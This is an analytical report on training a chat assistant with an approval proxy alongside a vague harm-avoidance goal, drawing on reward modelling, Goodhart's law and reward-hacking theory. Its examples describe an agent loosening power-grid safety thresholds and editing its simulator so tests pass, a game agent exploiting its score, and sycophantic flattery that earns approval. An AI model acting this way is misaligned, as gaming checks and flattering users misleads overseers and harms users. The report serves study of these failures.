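# Combining vague safety goals with measured proxies when optimising

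## The problem and the terms used

People who design optimising systems usually have several goals for them but can measure only some. A proxy is a measured quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. For example, clicks can be a proxy for enjoyment, exam marks for learning, and a thumbs-up for a good answer. Other goals, such as "do no harm", are stated only in words and have no measure. Combining proxies with these vague goals is a problem in decision theory and engineering as much as in computer science, and companies that train language models now face it in practice.

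A company might train a chat assistant with two goals. It wants users to approve of the replies, which it can measure by having users rate replies or choose between them. It also wants the assistant not to harm the person it advises, but it has only a verbal description of this goal, not a measure. The two goals can conflict. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies, which affirm what the user already believes, about 9% higher in quality than other replies, although the same research found that sycophancy can worsen users' judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model over this kind of flattery.

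Suppose a user writes that she will resign tomorrow and live on her savings and income from trading shares, and she asks for a resignation letter. The assistant has three candidate replies, each with a helpfulness score h, which predicts her approval, and a safety score s, which stands for how well the reply avoids harming her. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the numbers are invented.

| Reply | What it contains | h | s |
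|---|---|---|---|
| A | A glowing letter with tomorrow's date, and praise for her courage | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | The letter, plus a calculation of how long her savings would last and a suggestion to wait | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | A refusal to help | 0.20 | 1.00 |

### Four difficulties that look alike

"We can't measure harm" can mean at least four things, and more data helps with only some of them.

Part of the difficulty is cost. To find out whether replies like A leave people worse off, the company would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who got other replies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows how much work this can take. Its researchers set participants a daily task, either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games, and sent them reminders to do it. They interviewed participants at the start and the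 end, surveyed them in between on loneliness, self-esteem and much else, and surveyed them again four weeks later. Nobody can do that for every reply in a training run. Still, the question has an answer, and with more money the company could collect more data and get closer to it.

Noise is error that varies from one rating to the next. A rater might skim reply A, miss the date on the letter and mark the reply harmless, but notice the date on another day. If each rater labels a clear case correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of fifteen over 99%. Extra ratings therefore remove almost all the noise when errors are independent. But if most raters favour replies that take the user's side, adding more raters won't remove that bias.

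Raters who read carefully may also disagree because they hold different values. One thinks an adult's savings are her own business, while another thinks an adviser who keeps quiet about the risk has let her down. If people split 60 to 40 on this, a poll of a hundred measures the split to within about ten percentage points, and a poll of ten thousand to within about one. Even with the larger poll, the company still has to decide whose view to train on.

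Vagueness can remain even when there is only one rater and she knows all the facts. Suppose the user sends the letter from reply A, loses a third of her savings, enjoys the year more than any before it, and ends up in a better job than the one she left. A careful person who knows all this may still be unable to say whether the reply harmed her, because the meaning of "harm" doesn't settle the question. Philosophers call this a borderline case. The *Vagueness* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A case is only relatively borderline to the extent that a better test can settle it, as when a boy looks neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese until his mother works out his body mass index. It is absolutely borderline if no possible inquiry could settle it. In this report, a goal is vague if it has absolute borderline cases.

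Designers should be slow to conclude that a term is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a snake's tail to show how a false claim of indeterminacy ends inquiry too early. The question of where the tail begins seems to have no answer, but anyone can find the tail by tracing down from the rib cage. Similarly, a company that declares harm vague on the first day gives itself an excuse never to run the trial. Vagueness also differs from ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out that "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague, because it may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a designer has settled on emotional harm, it is still unclear what counts.

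Real ratings mix slips, differing values and borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected independent labels from more than one annotator on 225 prompts, and 27.5% of the prompts changed between harmful and safe. That figure is high, but the researchers deliberately chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. They also compared different people, so all three causes contribute in unknown proportions. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated each of 150 prompts for harm. Ratings varied most on prompts of middling to high harm, a pattern that either vagueness or a clash of values would produce. The raters' recorded traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings (7% once the model allowed traits to interact), though most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. These raters were judging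 users' requests, so the result applies to an assistant's replies only by analogy.

One can pull part of the mixture apart. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each rater whether a written rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. They average the two answers into a number x, which is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 where the answers fail to line up. With m as the mean of x over all raters, disagreement on the case is

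d = 4m(1 − m) = [average of 4x(1 − x)] + 4 × [variance of x]

The average captures indecision within each rater, and the variance captures differences between raters. If ten raters all give 0.5, d = 1 and all of it comes from indecision. If five give 1 and five give 0, d is again 1, but all of it comes from the split between confident raters. Noise has no term of its own, since a careless answer can add to either part, and a rater also gives 0.5 when the rule doesn't cover the case. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted even when researchers collected more judgements or gave annotators more context.

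The separation matters because the remedies differ. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend training and quality control where annotators misread the task, clearer wording where the safety policy is unclear, and deliberation where people's values differ. They concede that unclear wording and differing values overlap, since clarifying a word like "harm" requires a value judgement.

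### From ratings to a trained assistant

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for an option with a high value on a numerical objective. A policy is the rule that chooses actions. For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a message. The reward is the number given to a reply, and training changes the policy so that its replies receive higher rewards.

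No formula returns a reward for a resignation letter, so companies fit one to human choices. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers then adjust a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, until its numbers predict those picks. The Bradley-Terry formula links the rewards r_A and r_B to the picks:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

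If two replies have equal rewards, the model predicts that raters will pick each one half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that raters will pick the reply with the higher reward 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Fitting the model means minimising −log P, averaged over the picks that raters actually made. The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so a single reward has no meaning on its own, and adding 5 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

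A gap of 1 fits both a population in which everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 27% of the time and one in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The formula therefore cannot distinguish noise from disagreement, and firm disagreement is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found annotators preferring opposite replies in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. After reading a sample, they attributed most of these disagreements to matters such as length, format or an unclear request; errors played a part in 14% of the sampled pairs from one dataset and 24% from the other. The reward models' scores hid much of this disagreement. One model, which they fitted to combined helpfulness scores on a five-point scale, gave two replies an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed,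 compared with 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies.

Optimisation moves the assistant's behaviour away from where it started. The starting point is the reference policy, and the usual measure of the movement is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability of reply y under the new policy, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and the sum runs over all replies. The result is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on replies that the reference policy rarely gave. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A, B and C a third of the time each. A new policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each has a KL divergence of 0.06. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10.

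The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It does not change the model. If A, B and C are equally likely and h is the only score, the averages are as follows.

| n | Chance of returning A | Average h | Average s | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0 |
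| 2 | 56% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 99.8% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates replies, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The objective usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training maximises the average reward minus β × KL. The designer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference.

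### Goodhart's law and the second proxy

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the example of a program in a boat-racing game that collected a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They also warn that human approval is a flawed proxy because a system can earn it by deception. A proxy and the true goal often rise together at first and then diverge, which makes the failure easy to miss.

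Goodhart's law, which people usually apply to the goal they can measure, also applies to the vague goal once somebody gives it a number. Suppose the company asks raters how safe each reply is, fits a second reward model to their answers and calls its output s. The objective now contains two measured quantities, neither of which is harm itself. Training will favour whatever raises s, which might be real care for the user or a paragraph of boilerplate warnings. Reply C already shows the gap between the score and actual harm. It scores 1.00 because a refusal contains no harmful advice, but the user may well still resign tomorrow without anyone having asked about her savings.

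With a vague goal, this gap consists of errors and decisions. A score that rates a clearly harmful reply as safe is wrong. In an absolute borderline case, there is no fact about whether the reply is safe, so the score records somebody's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the word "child". Nobody can make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, though a person may adopt that cut-off for a purpose and defend it as simple and close to ordinary use. Optimisation exploits the errors in a score and makes them worse. It also spreads the decisions across every conversation the assistant has, which is a good reason to write down who made them and why.

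### Pareto-optimal replies

One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A reply is Pareto-optimal if no available reply dominates it. Going from A to B loses 0.25 of helpfulness and gains 0.50 of safety, and going from B to C loses 0.50 of helpfulness and gains 0.20 of safety, so all three are Pareto-optimal. A fourth reply, D, at (0.60, 0.70), might be B's letter with a muddled calculation. B dominates D, so the company can discard D without deciding how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth.

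The test uses only the order of the replies on each score. Stretching or squeezing the s scale doesn't change the result, which suits a vague goal, since raters may be confident that B is safer than A but have little reason to place them exactly 0.50 apart. But the flattering letter and the flat refusal both pass, so the company needs a further rule for trading the scores against each other to choose between A, B and C. The test also doesn't protect against wrong scores. If the raters had mistakenly given B a safety score of 0.25, A would have dominated it, and the company would have discarded the reply that most people would want from their own adviser.

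## What happens to a safety goal left out of the objective

Scoring harm is expensive and the score will be partly wrong, so the company could train on approval alone. The reference policy is already fairly careful with people's savings, and it might stay careful while training raises approval. Whether it does depends mostly on whether gaining approval conflicts with avoiding harm.

### Attributes that compete for one budget

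*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about, and more of any attribute means more utility. Each attribute has a lower bound. A constraint limits the possible combinations, and increasing any attribute brings the world closer to that limit, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The person gives an optimiser a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The optimiser then moves the world, by any route, towards the state where the proxy is highest.

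Suppose utility is √x1 + √x2, where x1 is approval and x2 is care for the user's interests. The budget is x1 + x2 ≤ 10, and neither attribute can be negative. The assistant starts at (3, 3), and the proxy is x1 alone.

| State (x1, x2) | Utility | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.46 | Start, with 4 units of budget unused |
| (7, 3) | 4.38 | The optimiser has spent the unused budget on x1 |
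| (9, 1) | 4.00 | It has begun taking budget from x2 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | The proxy is at its maximum |

Utility peaks at (7, 3) and then falls, which is over-optimisation. It stays above its starting value until x2 falls to about 0.10, so someone who only compared the assistant with the original would see an improvement almost to the end.

The collapse of x2 doesn't depend on the square roots. If the optimiser stopped with some x2 left, it could still raise the proxy by shifting a little from x2 to x1, so it would not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with any number of attributes, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in any state the process settles on.

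That state may or may not be bad. Two conditions together guarantee that it is. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the constraint and reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Then, whatever level of utility you name, optimising the incomplete proxy ends below it, and a cleverer choice of attributes or a different algorithm won't help. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two of the four went into the proxy, optimisation eventually produced a net loss.

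### Changing the proxy along the way

As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human check the state at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the optimiser off. The human chooses the new proxy by comparing the attributes' sensitivities. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the budget that increase uses. At (7, 3) the sensitivity of x1 is 1/(2√7) = 0.19 and that of x2 is 1/(2√3) = 0.29, so the human should switch the proxy to x2. The optimiser then moves budget from x1 to x2 until the sensitivities are equal at (5, 5), where utility is 4.47, the most this budget allows.

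In general, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any increase in the proxy near the current state also increases utility. The human can repeat such steps until the sensitivities level out. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, and the human always names the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

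This requires a lot of both the optimiser and the human. The optimiser has to be "efficient", which *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement with the proofs, explains as never lowering an omitted attribute without purpose. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of x2 for a tiny gain in x1. The human has to return before the state has moved far, and the optimiser must not interfere with the update. The human also has to know how much each attribute matters at that moment and be able to add any of them to the proxy, including the one that nobody could measure.

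The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, and anyone who knew all the sensitivities would have little need for a proxy. He suggests a less demanding routine of building the best proxy available, running it, stopping when things get worse and trying again. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. But even that is hard to know in the case of the resignation letter, because the user's savings run down over months, a fall in the market might be to blame, and her case may be borderline.

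### Which condition fits a chat assistant

Neth mainly criticises the compactness condition, which he considers both too weak and too strong. The condition is too weak because it guarantees a loss only when some lower bound is low enough. If the assistant in the worked example starts at (2, 2), utility rises from 2.83 to 3.16 when the optimiser moves to (10, 0), so maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a floor. Square-root utility has a floor of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the worked example, yet utility still falls when the optimiser starts from (3, 3).

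Neth proposes two other conditions.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance implies only that maximising the proxy misses the best state. It holds in the example from either start, because the best state is (5, 5). Actual Balance implies that the optimiser ends in a worse state than it started in. The best state with x2 = 0 is worth 3.16, which is less than (3, 3) is worth but more than (2, 2), so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Among starts with equal amounts of both attributes, it holds only above 2.5 of each.

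Actual Balance fits a chat assistant better than Compactness does. Compactness requires that things can get worse without limit, but a single reply can probably do only limited harm. Actual Balance also needs only a ranking of states, and Neth allows the ranking to have gaps. That suits a vague goal, since people who can't say how much harm an assistant does may still be able to say which of two assistants is worse.

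To apply it, the company would ask whether people prefer the current assistant to the best-liked possible assistant that takes no care of its users. If the reference policy is already careful, they probably do, and Actual Balance holds. If the reference policy is a raw text predictor that can barely hold a conversation, they may not, and training on approval alone could be a large improvement even if the resulting assistant flatters people. Leaving safety out of the objective therefore becomes riskier as the reference policy gets better.

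Both accounts assume that the attributes trade off against each other, which is only partly true of an assistant. Reply A is more helpful than reply B but less safe. But reply B is both safer and more helpful than reply D, because it correctly calculates how long her savings will last. Training on approval creates no incentive to remove safety that also makes replies more helpful.

The three replies show the same rise and fall when they do compete. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply's true value is h + s, and the company uses best-of-n sampling on h alone. The average true value is 1.32 with one sample, 1.33 with two, 1.30 with four and 1.25 with sixteen, although Reply B, worth 1.50, was available throughout. A company that stopped at two samples would have done no damage. Neth also points out that his results concern the long run and do not establish how fast things go wrong.

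### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even where the employer has a good measure of performance. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Another is home remodelling, where few contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are a nuisance and easy to measure. They argue that such a bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy, detail and good advice, which the homeowner can't measure.

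A small version of their model shows how this works. Let t1 and t2 be the changes in an employee's effort on a measured task and an unmeasured task, compared with what she does on a fixed wage. The employer values a unit of each at B1 and B2. The employee's private cost is

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + k·t1·t2

where k, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The employer pays a bonus α for each unit of t1 and nothing for t2. The employee maximises α·t1 − C, which gives

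t1 = α/(1 − k²) and t2 = −kα/(1 − k²)

The bonus raises effort on the measured task and lowers it on the unmeasured one. Since the bonus is only a transfer between the two people, their joint gain is B1·t1 + B2·t2 − C, which works out as

[(B1 − k·B2)·α − ½α²] / (1 − k²)

This is highest at α = B1 − k·B2.

If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and don't interfere (k = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. The best bonus falls to 0.5 at k = 0.5 and approaches zero as k approaches 1. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one and k = 0.5, the best bonus is already zero. If the unmeasured task is worth still more, the employer should pay the employee to do less of the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also includes the employee's dislike of risk, which reduces the bonus further, but the unmeasured task lowers the bonus even without it.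 In their model of the builder, attention moves freely between tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, so a fixed wage is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

For the assistant, α corresponds to how strongly training rewards approval, so a company without a usable safety score could respond by rewarding approval less strongly. But the analogy fails in several ways.

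Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some amount of work and will divide it among tasks as the employer prefers, so an employee on a fixed wage still works. But a policy that receives no reward does not change, so the equivalent of a fixed wage is to keep the reference policy. Any careful behaviour then has to come from earlier training.

Writing a warm paragraph also doesn't tire a policy out before it writes a careful one, so k has to come from the replies and the people who rate them. If users dislike being told to wait before resigning, k is high. If the company finds a way to word the warning that users appreciate, k falls, and the company can safely train harder on approval.

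In the model, the bonus doesn't change the employee's preferences, so cancelling it restores her old behaviour. Training does change the policy, so removing the reward afterwards doesn't bring the care back, and the company has to retrain the system or return to a saved copy.

For work that is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend restricting what else the employee may do, or dividing the work so that one person has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest. A company might copy the second method by using approval to train a model that drafts letters, and leaving financial advice to a separate model that it never trains on approval. Their evidence comes from sales forces and fast-food franchises, so using either method for AI is only a suggestion.

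### Proxies that can't mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that omits safety but is harmless however hard anyone optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this hope an exact form. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward function are unhackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains no pair π and π′ with

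J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, a move to a policy that the proxy scores higher can never reduce the true reward. Ties are allowed.

They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, it is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

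This stops working once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom nine days in ten. The proxy scores the attic robot higher, 1 to 0.9, but the true reward scores it lower, 1 to 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing, so if two reward functions weight those frequencies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Over the set of all randomised policies, an unhackable proxy must therefore either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant, which makes it useless. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help.

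A language model assigns probabilities to replies, so the set of policies that training can reach is of this kind. But if the set is finite, as when the company is choosing between six finished models, useful unhackable proxies always exist, although user approval is not guaranteed to be one of them.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It calls a proxy hackable if a misleading pair of policies exists, even if training never finds that pair. It also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that scores badly on dishes but happens to solve climate change. They suggest counting a wrong ranking only when the true rewards differ by more than some amount ε. A vague goal needs a similar tolerance anyway, because borderline pairs have no correct ranking.

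### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In one example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the code still passes.

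They define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the best that a policy can do when chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes, and they picture it as useless but benign. The lower one is the result of expertly maximising a reward function unrelated to those wishes, which they take to be worth close to zero. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold V set between the two. To stay above V, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

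(1/p) × KL(V ‖ v)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The number v is slightly above the lower baseline. The KL term compares a coin that lands heads with probability V to one that lands heads with probability v.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximises it perfectly. What the designer values is independent of what is attainable. Each outcome's value is also independent of every other's, so learning that one user regretted resigning would provide no evidence about the next user. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups must still be independent.

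The size of the bound depends on the numbers used. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two replies supplies at most one bit, so the company would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is expensive but possible for a large developer. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total using illustrative figures rather than measurements. They assume that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent takes terabytes, and that the designer must specify millions or billions of such outcomes as a contingency plan.

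The result is more worrying for long-running agents that can change much of their surroundings than for an assistant that writes letters. A rater who reads a letter judges something close to the action itself, and a single letter can't change much. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent under limited optimisation pressure can beat the higher baseline even when its objective carries little information.

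### When the goal can stay out

The company can reasonably leave harm out of the objective if approval and safety don't compete. It can test this before training by drawing several replies to each message, keeping those with the highest predicted approval, and asking people whether the kept replies are more harmful than ordinary ones. It can also leave harm out if it trains only lightly on approval, or if the reference policy is so poor that Actual Balance fails. A careful assistant that the company intends to train hard on approval meets none of these conditions, so the company has to include harm in the objective or use it to limit the objective in some other way.

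Even a rough score may prevent most of the loss. In the worked example, leaving out x2 lowers utility by 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. Neth calls this the ideal proxy loss, and it is the most utility that anyone should give up to replace the proxy with true utility. If the company adds √x2 to an objective of √x1 at half its proper weight, the optimiser settles at (8, 2) with a utility of 4.24, which recovers 1.08 of the 1.31. With a tenth of the proper weight, utility ends at 3.46, about where it started.

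These figures assume diminishing returns and a score that actually measures x2. If the score counts warnings but not whether anyone worked out how long the savings would last, that calculation becomes the omitted attribute, and training can reduce it just as it would have reduced safety as a whole.

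## Giving a vague safety goal a score

An objective has to be numerical, so a company that wants to include "does not harm the user" has to score each reply. It could measure what happens to users, ask yes-or-no questions about the reply, grade how harmful it is, compare replies in pairs, or penalise side effects in general. Somebody has to decide the borderline cases with any of these methods, which differ mainly in who decides and when.

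### Measuring outcomes

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts from a plain-language description of the task. The designer lists every objective she can think of and asks why each one matters. She then asks the same about the answers, until she has a set of fundamental objectives that covers the task. In the paper's driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time", "drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". For each fundamental objective, she then finds one or more measurable proxies, which the paper calls outcome variables. For example, trip duration is a proxy for time, and peak acceleration is a proxy for collisions.

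For the resignation letter, the designer might ask why the assistant should mention the risk. One answer is that the user should know how long her savings will last, because she should have enough money to live on until she finds work. "Enough" is vague too, but a bank balance is easier to argue about than harm in general.

Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has a measurable proxy, and suggest redefining the objective if it has none. They also list three problems with proxies and a remedy for each.

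| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| No measurable proxy exists | Split the objective into more concrete ones that have proxies |
| Nobody can observe the proxy during training | Use an observable variable from earlier in the causal chain |
| The system can game the proxy | Use a varied set of proxies, so that gaming all of them at once requires behaviour close to the real objective |

Using a variety of proxies helps only if they fail in different ways. A single paragraph of boilerplate would raise all three of these: a count of warnings, a count of disclaimers and a rater's impression of caution.

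The designer usually ends up with more variables than she can practically measure. Shi and Knox choose among them with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Each variable has a cost, and the designer marks the ones she needs to account for. A variable counts as covered if she selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. She wants the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every marked variable.

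Suppose the company cares about the user's savings a year later, which cost 50 units to measure. Her savings depend on the market's returns, which cost 1 to measure, and on how long she waits before resigning, which costs 20. Her wait depends on whether the reply includes a calculation of how long her savings would last, which costs 1 to check. The company can cover her savings by measuring them directly for 50, by measuring the wait and the market's returns for 21, or by checking for the calculation and measuring the market's returns for 2. The method picks the last option because it is the cheapest. Shi and Knox prove that a selection works exactly when it includes a variable on every path from a variable with no causes to a marked variable. Finding the cheapest selection is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard network algorithms solve efficiently.

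The easier check is only as reliable as the causal graph. People delay resigning for many reasons, and if the graph leaves those out, the company learns little about the wait by checking for the calculation. Training can also break the link between the calculation and the wait, because a policy rewarded for the calculation alone might put it where nobody reads it. Shi and Knox criticise rewards that encode how people think a task should be done instead of the outcome they want, yet choosing variables from early in the causal chain is a step back towards such rewards. They report no experiment, so nobody knows yet whether designers who follow the procedure end up with better objectives.

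### Asking yes-or-no questions

Another approach is to score only the text of the reply, not what happens afterwards. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that OpenAI says it had used since it launched GPT-4 (*Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*). The researchers found that language models classify text more accurately when answering one narrow question than when applying a long policy all at once. The researchers therefore broke the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank replies by which propositions are true. If the assistant should refuse a request, a polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal lower, and a reply that complies lowest.

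A grader model reads the conversation and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" is a feature, φ. The total reward adds weighted features to the score from a reward model for helpfulness:

r_total = r_helpful + w1·φ1 + w2·φ2 + …

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which the policy ranks reply a above reply b, they computed a loss:

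max(0, 1 + r_total(b) − r_total(a))

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 higher than the other. In the resignation example, replies A and B have helpfulness scores of 0.95 and 0.70. If the only proposition is "states how long the savings will last", and the grader gives it a probability of 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, the loss for ranking B above A is max(0, 1.25 − 0.9w), where w is the proposition's weight. The loss reaches zero when w is about 1.39. The real calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights to fit. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to refine the grader's prompts.

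They compared three versions of a large model. Team members judged the replies to 353 prompts without seeing which model had written each one.

| Training data | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

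F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either is low. The model trained with rules scored higher than the one trained with human ratings because it made fewer needless refusals, but it was slightly less safe. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, an automated check found no unsafe content in 96.0% of its replies, compared with 99.8% for the model trained with human ratings. The method also depends on a strong grader. Average accuracy on the propositions was 94% for the largest grader but only 44%, worse than chance, for the smallest.

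Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a precise policy about which requests are unsafe and how the assistant should respond. The propositions therefore apply earlier decisions about vague cases. This works well for apologies and refusals. They concede that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and advising someone who wants to resign is arguably more like that. A reply could satisfy every proposition about savings and still lead her to a bad decision.

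### Grading severity

A severity grade is a single overall judgement tied to written descriptions. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a language model scores medical answers from 1 to 5. A 3, labelled "borderline", means the answer isn't overtly harmful but leaves out important safety information, lacks caution or could mislead. A 4 means it could plausibly contribute to harm, and a 5 means it is clearly dangerous. A grader can consider things that nobody listed in advance, but has to interpret words like "plausibly". "Borderline" here means a moderate level of harm rather than a borderline case in the philosophical sense, so an answer can be a clear 3 or fall on the border between 3 and 4.

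Written criteria make a grader more reliable. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which used a language model's scores as a training reward, adding explicit guidelines brought them closer to human scores.

The five-point medical scale gives its best score to an appropriate refusal, which could teach an assistant to prefer reply C. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by also counting the harm of leaving things out. The study used 100 cases based on real requests that doctors had sent to specialists, and three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and scores from 4 to 6 are uncertain. An imaginary adviser that did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems tested, but a score that treated doing nothing as safe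 would have ranked it first. Omissions made up over 80% of the AI systems' severe errors.

Precise definitions help raters agree on what "severe" means. The clinicians in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used World Health Organization classes that run from no harm to death. An outcome is severe if the patient has symptoms, needs life-saving or other major treatment, and suffers either a shortened life or major lasting harm.

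Grades rank replies by how bad they are but don't measure how much worse one grade is than the next, and a designer who averages them treats every step as equally bad. One reply graded 5 and three graded 1 have the same average as four replies graded 2, although most people would much rather have the four mild ones.

### Comparing replies in pairs

Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices requires neither a scale nor a list of questions, and the model's scores can reflect considerations that nobody wrote down. But only the gaps between scores have meaning, so no score marks the point where a reply becomes safe enough. Raters also have to pick a winner when both replies in a pair are dangerous.

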